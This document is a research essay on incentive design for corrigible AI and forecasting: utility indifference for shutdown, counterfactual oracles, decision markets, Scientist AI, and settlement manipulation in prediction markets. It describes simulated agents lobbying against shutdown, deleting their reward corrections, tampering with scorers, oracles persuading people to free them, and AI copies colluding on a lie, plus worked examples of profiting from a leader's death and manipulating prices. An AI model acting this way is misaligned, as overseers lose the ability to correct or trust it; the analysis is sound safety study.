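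But this method requires a utility function that someone can edit, and today's language models don't have a separate one. The designer also has to write S, which means defining a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent partway through constructing a building. If it stops its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down everything it has started, it may need to keep running for days.

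### Holtman's more robust version

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to turn indifference into a safety layer that engineers could add to any utility-maximizing agent. The paper tests the idea on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and can predict its world perfectly. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the public will press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

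Without any correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman first tried a fixed correction that raised the reward for electric cars after the press. Among the rewards tested, in steps of 0.5, only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one, as Soares and colleagues' first two theorems would suggest.

The 2015 compensation term also failed. It depends on what the agent expects if there is no press, but this agent knows exactly when the press will come, so the probability of no press is zero and the formula is undefined. Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, and the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

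Dropping the conditions from the formula helped, but the calculation still started one step before the press and so included the agent's last action. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, the cars were worth 18 under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones, which gave it a bonus of 36. Future rewards count for less in this model, so an agent with enough lobbying power tried to hasten the press to collect the bonus sooner.

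Holtman's own correction is based on the state of the world when the button is pressed. It gives the agent what it could still earn from there under the old rewards, minus what it can earn under the new ones. At every level of lobbying power that Holtman reports for this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, without lobbying.

A second addition keeps the agent from neglecting shutdown. In one simulation, something will break the electric assembly line at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The indifferent agent doesn't do this, because it plans as if the button will never matter. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with the new rewards couldn't reach a minimum score. The agent then protected the line. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason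 to lobby.

The agent still has no direct incentive to avoid pressing or disabling its own button. When either action raised car production by 1% as a side effect, the agent took it. Holtman proposes making tampering difficult. For example, a remote center could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the center.

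Holtman also stored the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or somebody else could change it. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless something gave it a reason not to, and Holtman's agent does normally protect its reward function, including the part that applies after a press. But it agreed to delete the correction in exchange for six extra petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars required to 5,006. Holtman warns that if the penalty is too large, the agent may devote a lot of resources to guarding the reward function against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

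Holtman proves that the corrected agent behaves as intended under certain conditions. The main one is that it succeeds in preserving its reward function, and another is that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function it is running. If that second condition fails, the agent can build a device that wrecks the factory whenever it detects an agent running purely on the new rewards. The real agent never triggers the device because it runs on the combined function. But the compensation is calculated using an imagined agent that runs on the new rewards alone and would trigger it. This lowers the amount subtracted, which raises the compensation. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and fixes it with a version of the calculation in which the imagined agent looks the same as the real one from the outside.

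Holtman's follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), uses indifference to let people revise an agent's utility function repeatedly. It also describes an agent that provably meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, plus Holtman's added requirement that the agent stay able to shut down. This agent may still lobby people for other reasons.

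## Counterfactual oracles: reward answers only when no one reads them

Holtman's factory agent needs an elaborate correction because it acts on the world at every step. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, affects the world only through the people who read its answers, so its designer can use a simpler correction, which is to reward an answer only if nobody reads it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

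Chan found that a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for changing the outcome to make it easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them, so the chance of a run depends on the published forecast, p. In the example, that chance is

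p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, meaning each is correct once the newspaper prints it. The table shows the AI's expected score under the squared-error rule, where 0 is perfect.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

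The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, even though that forecast is about five percentage points too high and probably ruins the bank. It scores well because near-certain outcomes are easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions that, in the worst case, this incentive could favor a person's death, because a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

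Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if no other report ties with the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single self-fulfilling forecast in which the forecaster still does better by reporting something else. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one if the forecaster's influence is limited. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

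### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the influence from the score instead. They deliberately assume a very capable oracle. In their model, at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would give that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle works as follows:

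1. People ask about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, a random erasure event E hides the answer.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic scorer records it, waits for the true value of F from a source that people chose in advance, and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

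The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of E times its expected score given E. The answer can't change the probability of E or, in the erased cases, the value of F. All it can change is its own distance from the truth, so the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

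In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 15% if the newspaper prints no forecast, and that one forecast in a hundred is erased. An answer of 15% has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.1275, or about −0.0013. Announcing a certain run has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.85, or −0.0085, so the oracle no longer gains by starting a panic. It also gains nothing from a message that persuades people to release it, because people read the message only after the oracle has received a reward of zero, and in the erased cases the message is scored as a bad forecast.

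Unlike a freeze, this design doesn't require anyone to estimate V, because the oracle gets no reward from anything that happens after people read its answer.

The oracle still has an incentive to influence whether the erasure happens. It gets 0 if there is no erasure and expects −0.1275 if there is one, so it would do better if erasures never happened. If the scoring rule gave positive scores instead, more frequent erasures would raise its expected score. The design doesn't remove this incentive and relies on keeping the random device out of the oracle's reach.

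### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the first company makes 25, the next makes 24, and so on down to 0. If people see it, investors and customers respond, and the company makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the published prediction is 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

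The network learned only from erased cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases that people read. This is because, under the formula, a network that has learned the unread profits perfectly still underestimates each published company's profit by 30% of its unread profit. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error is about 19, which means a typical miss of more than 4.

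An oracle that learned from the published cases would give different answers. For the company whose profit is 6 when no one reads the prediction, it would settle on 10.5, because publishing that prediction leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 is also accurate, but for the case where no prediction is published.

The experiment confirms that this reward teaches a network to predict E(F | E), as the algebra already implied. It only weakly tests resistance to manipulation, because a network with one hidden layer that outputs a single number has little scope for manipulation.

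### Ways the design can fail

Adding a second oracle can undo the protection. Suppose two oracles each predict the profit of the company that makes 6 unread. Each has a separate 1% chance of erasure, and when one answer is erased, people read the other. When the first oracle earns its score, there is then a 99% chance that people have read the second oracle's answer. If both give the same answer o, it has to satisfy

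o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. That is almost the answer an ordinary oracle would give. In the bank example, two such oracles could both settle on a forecast close to 90%, each accurately predicting the panic that the other one's forecast will cause.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to forbid anyone from putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. A single random device that erases both answers together would also work. Either is easy to arrange inside one laboratory, but much harder if competing companies run their own oracles and all forecast the same share price.

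The oracle's answers also depend on what people do when they don't see them. A health ministry that has lost its epidemic forecast might close schools to be safe. E(F | E) would then be a forecast of the epidemic under an unusually cautious ministry. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still test the treatment in the erased cases, so the hospital has to commit to running a trial even if it gets no advice from the oracle.

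Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions more generally. Anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise, that nobody reads it, is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. This is a serious problem for a founder asking whether a start-up will succeed, because investors will react to the forecast. It matters much less for warnings. A government that reads a forecast of 10,000 flood deaths will evacuate people, so the forecast will not come true, but the government needed to know how many people would die without a warning.

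A more practical difficulty is that scores can be rare and slow to arrive. An oracle that answers one question a day, with a 1% chance of erasure, gets three or four scored answers a year. If the questions are about events ten years away, it gets its first score after a decade. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to group many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores, which gives the oracle more to learn from, but people then lose all those answers at once. Erasing more often early in training would also help, because the answers are poor then and nobody would miss them.

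The argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scorer. In the erased cases, the answer still goes into a computer, and an answer that exploited a bug in the scorer could earn a perfect score. People can't catch this because nobody may look at an erased answer before the scorer has given the reward. The best defense is probably to make the scorer very simple. If it accepts only a number between 0 and 100, subtracts the true value and squares the result, there is little to exploit. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, also restricts the answers. People read its answers before it gets its reward, but it can choose only from a short list that they consider safe.

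Even with a perfect scorer, training may produce a system that pursues something other than its own reward, such as the rewards of its later copies. Developers will probably ask a nearly identical oracle a similar question tomorrow, and a system that cared about those copies could use the answers people read to increase their rewards. The erasure gives the system no reason to care about later copies, but doesn't rule out that it will.

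The system also might not learn the right counterfactual, and training on old records can't settle whether it does. The AI published nothing at the time, so "what will happen" and "what would happen if nobody read this" have the same answer in every record. The answers differ only after people start using the system. Hudson lists this as one of four ways a model could start to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. Another is that the model searches through possible answers for the one with the best expected score.

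Random erasures help here if the oracle can't predict them, because it then has to answer without knowing whether anyone will read the answer. An oracle that predicted 10.5 for the company that makes 6 if no one reads the prediction would be wrong by 4.5 in every erased case, and training would correct it. But training can correct only behavior that appears in erased cases. If an oracle gives a dangerously persuasive answer once in a million questions, people will almost certainly read it.

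### Decision markets

People often consult forecasters to choose between several actions. They want to know what each action would lead to, not what would have happened if they had never asked. Hanson's decision markets are meant to provide these forecasts. The decision-maker opens one market for each action, picks the action with the best forecast, and voids the other markets.

Asking about each action separately deals with the influence forecasts have through the choice of action, but it gives forecasters a reason to steer that choice. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

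Suppose the manager pays $1,000 per point of improvement under the squared-error rule. Correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% is worth an expected $10, but only if the manager hires A. An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager will hire B. The expert can expect the $10 by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that this lie costs the expert nothing, because the manager voids the market on B.

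A lone forecaster has a similar incentive. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is −0.56. The forecaster gains by steering the decision-maker to the worse action, because its result is easier to predict.

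Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can fix this if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Hudson describes an asymmetric rule that can work, in which the expert picks the action and is paid in proportion to how well it turns out. But the decision-maker then has to assign a numerical value to every outcome, and according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), such a scheme can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action.

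Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose at random. The manager gives every action some chance of being taken, and divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. An expert who improves A's forecast then gets paid less often but proportionally more, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the manager hires B with probability 99% and A with probability 1%. An expert who honestly moves A's forecast from 60% to 70% has these prospects:

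| Result | Chance | Payment to the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager hires B | 99% | $0 |
| Manager hires A, who finishes on time | 0.7% | +$7,000 |
| Manager hires A, who finishes late | 0.3% | −$13,000 |

If A finishes on time, for example, the squared error is 0.09 with the new forecast and 0.16 with the old one. The improvement of 0.07 is worth $70, and dividing by 0.01 makes it $7,000. The expert's expected payment is still $10, however likely the manager is to hire A, so the expert can no longer earn more by lying about B.

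But the manager must be able to pay $7,000, and the expert must be able to lose $13,000, for information worth $10 to the expert. If the chance of hiring A were 0.1%, both sums would be ten times larger. Chen and colleagues proved that no payment rule can avoid this problem. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest probability of any action being taken approaches zero. If an action has no chance of being taken, no payment rule can make honesty about it strictly better than lying.

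The manager also has to follow through on the random choice. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible", since a manager who has learned that B is better will want to hire B. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same concern about having to take actions that look worse. Hiring the worse developer is only wasteful, but if one option would be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of taking it is too much.

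The counterfactual oracle's random event does less harm than a decision market's, because people lose an answer instead of a good decision. The oracle also doesn't need the market's large payments. Its answers can't affect the probability of an erasure, so a small probability reduces the expected reward of every answer by the same factor and leaves the best answer unchanged. In a decision market, the probability of each decision depends on the forecasts, so the payments have to cancel out those probabilities.

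### Two forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids randomizing by using at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. These rewards always sum to zero. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action raises every forecaster's score, so none gains on the others by doing it.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if one forecaster falsely claims that the first action has a 20% chance of success and another honestly says 50%, the decision-maker believes the 50% and takes the first action. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 to the honest forecaster. If the liar instead exaggerates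 a bad action's chance of success, the decision-maker may take that action, but the other forecaster can gain by predicting its result honestly.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can do better by changing its own report), the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, because nobody scores them. The paper also proves that a symmetric scoring rule must be zero-sum to guarantee the first result, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

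Hudson tested the zero-sum rule on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision-maker's choice of action. Without the rule, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, models that had already learned to steer the choice unlearned this faster under one version of zero-sum training than when Hudson only removed the reward for influence.

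The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters disagree, but the method still worked when Hudson made the models' forecasts differ at random. A bigger concern is that the rule cancels only the incentives that come from the score. If both forecasters are copies of one AI and share some other goal, they can tell the same lie and each score zero, the same score they would get if both were honest.

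### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most developed recent proposal for a predictor with nothing to gain from its predictions. An early version, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), borrowed from Armstrong and O'Rourke. People would ask the system for the probability of an event assuming that its answer has no effect, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. The question contains the counterfactual, so nobody has to discard any answers.

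According to the paper, this is risky because if the assumption contradicts what the system knows, the answer becomes zero divided by zero, as in Armstrong's 2010 scheme when the agent is certain of the event. Any number would then count as correct, and a system with hidden goals could pick whichever number served those goals. The paper proposes avoiding inconsistent questions and having a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

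Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely more on how the system learns. They would train Scientist AI on a fixed set of records to give the probabilities those records support. The training, which they call consequence-invariant, may not reward or penalize the system for what happens after people use its predictions. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which learns from real outcomes in the erased cases, Scientist AI would not learn from the results of its own predictions during a training run. Developers could add those results to the records for a later version.

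The system could still forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and Scientist AI, acting as a supervisor, estimates the consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of accuracy, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the limit is one in a million, though the theorem doesn't supply those numbers. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favors those errors. That is plausible, but nobody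 can check it until there is a concrete system to measure. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several such predictors interact, which is what causes problems for the counterfactual oracle.

Unlike the earlier version, the 2026 design is meant to give answers that stay correct after people read them. In the bank example, those answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. The software around the predictor would choose among them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful answer. Under that rule, it would presumably publish 10%.

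Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle report a range, which leaves nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, one end of the range is the probability of a run if the oracle says nothing. The other end is the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the last answer into account. If the chance of a run is 15% without a forecast, the range is 10% to 15%. This is precise enough to be useful, but it leaves out the possibility that a sufficiently alarming forecast would cause a panic. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. For this bank, that range would have to extend from 10% to at least 90%, which would tell depositors very little.

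## Can the reference value be moved?

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, a freeze needs a reference value. Anyone who can move that value, or pick a moment when it is wrong, may still gain from the event.

### Waiting for a good price

Suppose a trader holds frozen Yes contracts on a leader leaving office, which trade at 40 cents each, and could have the leader killed on any day. If the price is fair and moves in small steps, the trader gains nothing on average by waiting to strike until it reaches 60 cents. The price reaches 60 cents with some probability q and otherwise sinks to zero by the deadline. A fair price of 40 cents means that 0.60 × q = 0.40, so q is two-thirds. Waiting therefore pays 60 cents two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 40 cents, the same as striking today or leaving the leader alone.

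A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for choosing when to stop a martingale changes its average, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far. The theorem requires some limit on the process. With unlimited credit, for example, a gambler who doubled the stake after every loss would be sure to finish ahead. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) lists several conditions, any one of which is sufficient. One is that the process must stop eventually and its value must stay within fixed bounds. This fits event contracts well, because a contract has a deadline and its price stays between $0 and $1.

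The argument makes four assumptions, each of which can fail. It assumes that the price already reflects everything the trader knows, that the trader can't move the price, that the exchange pays the price at the exact moment of the event, and that the trader could otherwise get full value for the position by selling it or holding it to the deadline.

### Private knowledge

Suppose an aide with 100,000 Yes contracts learns that the leader has privately decided to stay. The contracts still trade at 40 cents, but the aide knows they are worth 10. If the leader dies today, the aide gets 40 cents per contract, which is 30 cents more than each is worth, or $30,000 more in total.

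In a deep market, the aide could make the same $30,000 without hurting anybody by selling before the news gets out. The aide could then pay 60 cents each for No contracts that are really worth 90. A death would freeze those at 60 cents and wipe out the expected profit, so the aide would have a reason to keep the leader alive. Private knowledge therefore creates a reason to kill only if the holder is unable or unwilling to sell the contracts. There may be too few buyers, the exchange may have halted trading, or a large sale might expose the aide as an insider.

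The optional stopping theorem doesn't cover a moment chosen with knowledge of the future, but such a moment doesn't always change the average. *A definition and some characteristic properties of pseudo-stopping times* (Nikeghbali and Yor, 2004) studies random times that depend on the future and still leave the average of every bounded martingale at its starting value. The paper also restates a result by Knight and Maisonneuve that is closer to the aide's situation. If the timing of the event depends on something the market has yet to learn, then for at least one martingale, the price at that moment is not the best estimate of the final payout. So in principle, a freeze would always overpay some contract, though an exchange may not list it.

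### Thin markets

The last price comes from one trade, perhaps for a single contract, but a freeze applies it to every contract. Suppose someone holds 100,000 contracts, and selling them all would push the price down evenly from 40 cents to 20. The holder would get an average of 30 cents per contract, or $30,000. If the leader dies before the sale, the freeze pays 40 cents per contract, or $40,000.

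The extra $10,000 matters only to somebody who wants to sell now. A patient holder who thinks 40 cents is the right price expects $40,000 anyway. But a holder might want to sell now because they need the money this week, or because they drove the price up to 40 cents by buying so many contracts and now can't find anyone to buy them.

The holder can also raise the last price before the event. If the cheapest offer is for 10 contracts at 45 cents each, buying them costs $4.50 and makes 45 cents the last price.

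| What the holder does | Proceeds, after the cost of any purchases |
| --- | --- |
| Sells all 100,000 contracts | $30,000 |
| Causes the death with the last price at 40 cents | $40,000 |
| Buys 10 contracts at 45 cents, then causes the death | $45,000 |

The No holders pay for the last $5,000, because they get 55 cents a contract instead of 60.

Pushing up a price usually costs money because the manipulator ends up owning overpriced contracts. Under the freeze, those contracts also pay out at the inflated price if the leader dies, so the manipulator loses nothing on them. If the attempt on the leader's life fails, the manipulator has overpaid by only 50 cents in total.

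### How people manipulate settlement prices

Economists first studied this weakness in futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a price set today. Many futures are settled in cash, meaning that the loser pays the winner the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the final day, and nobody delivers any goods. Kumar and Seppi (1990), in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, showed that a trader with no special knowledge can profit by taking a position in the futures and then trading the goods themselves to move that final market price. Suppose a trader has futures to buy 10,000 barrels of oil, and buying 1,000 barrels on the market raises the price by $1. The trader gains $10,000 on the futures and loses at most about $1,000 on the oil.

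In Kumar and Seppi's model, manipulators' profits shrink to zero as their number grows. Zhang (2019) found in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* that this kind of manipulation can leave everyone worse off, even though the contracts exist to help people reduce risk.

The clearest evidence from prediction markets comes from a Polymarket contract on Bitcoin, which Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) examined in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. At first, a single reading of the price, combined from many exchanges, decided the result. After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period.

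The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even odds and a small push could decide the result. About a quarter of the price movement in those periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading. These periods were disproportionately at night and on weekends, when a given amount of money moves the price most. When the late trading went against a side whose market price implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared to 1% in normal periods.

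They attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts. This figure calls for some caution because they chose the accounts by their profits in those same periods, and any group chosen that way will look skilled. The evidence from price reversals doesn't have this problem.

A killer has two advantages over these traders. Everyone knows when the Bitcoin contract settles, but only the killer knows when a death will freeze a contract, so other traders can't watch for a last-minute attempt to move the price. The killer can also choose an hour when hardly anyone is trading.

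### Averaging the price

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the Bitcoin contract on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much, and Dai and colleagues found that the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The accounts they identified as manipulators in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods, but made only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Any group chosen for its past profits would likely have earned less afterward, but probably not this much less. The manipulators don't appear to have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

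Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, worked out how to calculate such a price when traders have a stake in it. In their model, an administrator decides how much weight to give each transaction and wants the result to be as accurate as possible. They summarize an earlier version in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014). Small trades should get almost no weight, because they cost little to fake. They cite a report that oil traders offered a small amount at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price. The weight should rise with the size of the trade but then level off, so that one trader with a huge stake can't dominate.

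They also found that eliminating manipulation is usually impossible. Even where it is possible, the administrator would have to use the honest data so inefficiently that the price would become less accurate overall.

By this standard, Kalshi's default rule is weak, because a purchase of 10 contracts can set the reference value for millions. Ignoring small trades would be an easy improvement. Averaging the price over a long period is riskier, because a death can come just after important news. Suppose again that a trader holds 100,000 contracts at 40 cents. The table compares two cases. In one, the trader keeps the price at 45 cents for the last minute before the death. In the other, nobody pushes the price, but six hours before the death the leader publicly rules out resigning, and the price drops to 10 cents.

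| Reference value | Gain from a one-minute push | Gain from a death after the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last price | $5,000 | $0 |
| Average over 1 hour | $83 | $0 |
| Average over 24 hours | $3 | $22,500 |
| Average over 7 days | $0.50 | $28,900 |

Averaging also makes it more expensive to push the price up, because a contract bought at 45 cents freezes at a lower price. But with a 24-hour average, every Yes holder can see, without private knowledge, that the contracts would pay much more than they are worth if the leader died that evening.

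An hour works well in this example, though a rich holder might keep the price high for that long. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a large, biased trader among people who partly follow the market price. If other traders treat a high price as information, they will help keep it high.

### Cut-offs, limits and committees

Using a price from before the death doesn't by itself stop a holder who plans the murder from pushing that price up, because the holder knows when the death will come. If the exchange uses the price from 24 hours earlier, the holder can raise it on Monday and commit the murder on Tuesday.

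An earlier cut-off helps when the killing itself moves the price. A poisoned leader may spend a week in the hospital, and the chance of a resignation on health grounds could rise from 40% to 70% before the death. Under a last-price rule, Yes holders would get 70 cents. Kalshi can instead use the price from before the circumstances of the death became known, which would reduce the payout to 40 cents. The drawback is that this price could be a week old, and the leader's chance of leaving may have changed since then for unrelated reasons.

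Position limits work especially well against the gain from thin markets, because that gain grows with the square of the position. A bigger sale pushes the price down further, and the fall affects more contracts. In the example, selling 10,000 contracts instead of 100,000 would lower the price by 2 cents, so the average sale would be 1 cent below the starting price. The gain from a freeze would fall from $10,000 to $100. The aide's gain from private knowledge would fall only in proportion to the position, from $30,000 to $3,000.

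*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that a limit also makes it harder for any one trader to move the price. But the limit has to be tight. The 100,000 contracts in these examples can pay at most $100,000, far below the $7 million that Kalshi allows an individual on one presidential candidate.

A committee can respond to things a formula misses. It can see that a 45-cent price comes from 10 contracts bought minutes before a murder, and use 40 cents instead. If the holder expects the committee to catch four pushes in five, the expected gain from the push falls from $5,000 to $1,000. The committee is less useful against private knowledge. Unless the leader's decision to stay becomes public before the exchange settles the market, the committee has no reason to think 40 cents was too high.

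### Between the death and the report

A killer knows about the death before the exchange does. If the exchange freezes contracts at the last price before the news, the killer can push that price up after the leader is dead. This is safer than pushing it beforehand, because the attempt can no longer fail. The killer may also have hours to do it, since almost 14 hours passed between the first strike and the trading halt in the Khamenei market.

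The alternative is to freeze contracts at the last price before the death. Later trades then can't change the payout, but until the news breaks, only the killer knows what each contract will pay. If the reference value is 40 cents and the market drifts down to 30 in that time, the killer can buy at 30 and collect 40. If the market drifts up to 50, the killer can sell at 50 a contract that will pay 40.

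Canceling every trade made after the death, as Domer wanted Kalshi to do, would remove this profit. It would also undo trades by people who didn't know anything had happened, and the exchange would need a reliable time of death. Establishing that time may be impossible if the leader died in a bombed building or the government hid the death for a week.

A trading halt limits what people can do in the gap, but only once somebody suspects a death. It can also create the incentive it is meant to remove. If trading is halted over a false rumor of the leader's death, and the aide learns during the halt that the leader has decided to stay, the aide can't sell the contracts and would gain $30,000 if the leader died.

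### When the reference value is the agent's own estimate

The reference value for an AI system with a compensation term is the system's own expected utility, so there is no market price to move. The martingale argument applies here too. An agent that reasons correctly can't expect its estimate to rise, because if it did, it would already have raised the estimate. Suppose it expects 100 units and thinks that tomorrow's news is equally likely to change this to 120 or 80. A plan to get itself shut down only after good news would bring 120 half the time and 80 the other half, which still averages 100.

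This works only if the compensation keeps up with the agent's prospects. A fixed reward for shutting down becomes too low if the agent wins the lottery, and too high if its prospects get worse. For example, if the reward is 100 units and a factory fire leaves the agent with only 40 to gain from carrying on, it gains 60 more when somebody presses the shutdown button. Valued-policy laws have the same fault when a house loses value.

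Keeping the compensation current takes a lot of work. Soares and colleagues note that in a realistic setting, the agent needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations it could have had so far. With only ten possible observations at each step, there are a billion sequences of observations after nine steps. The designers can't write down all the bonuses and penalties in advance, so the system has to estimate them as it goes along.

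If a separate program makes the estimates, the agent may learn where its estimates are wrong. Suppose the program values every half-built factory at 40 units, but the agent knows that one with bad foundations is worth only 10. The agent is then in the same position as the aide with the overpriced contracts, and gains 30 units from a shutdown. It could even build factories with bad foundations to collect this gain.

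Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend calculating the compensation from the agent's own probabilities, which removes this mismatch. But the agent might still be able to tamper with its own beliefs. If it expects 100 units and can make its later self expect 200, its compensation for a shutdown will be based on 200.

### Deleting the compensation

Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward for switching an agent from goal A to goal B has a different weakness. The agent loses nothing by deleting the correction, because the correction makes up for anything that could ruin the agent's later work on B, including changes to its own reward function such as this deletion.

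Suppose the agent could earn 100 under A and will earn 50 under B if its reward function survives, but nothing if it doesn't. The table below shows the totals according to the agent's present reward function. The last column uses Armstrong and O'Rourke's fix, with a correction that subtracts only 99% of what the agent expects from B.

| Later self | Earned under B | Total with the exact correction | Total with the 99% correction |
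| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works as intended | 50 | 50 + (100 − 50) = 100 | 50 + (100 − 49.5) = 100.5 |
| Ruined | 0 | 0 + (100 − 0) = 100 | 0 + (100 − 0) = 100 |

The fix gives the agent half a unit for staying intact. That is enough to prevent careless deletion, but a larger reward can outweigh it. In Holtman's simulation, an agent gave up its correction for six extra cars. Subtracting less would protect the correction better, but it would also give the agent more reason to neglect A and prepare for B before the switch. Even when 99% is subtracted, the agent will sacrifice up to 1 unit under A to earn an extra 100 under B. The designer has to choose between an agent that is completely indifferent and one that cares enough to preserve the correction.

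### Rewards that the agent can't influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest making the reward depend on an unriggable event, one whose probability the agent's actions can't change. Their concert robot can rig the event "this guest has a wristband" by handing one to everybody. They replace it with "this guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID", which depends only on the guest's age. The robot can no longer earn reward for serving a teenager by handing them a wristband, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. It doesn't have to check anyone's ID.

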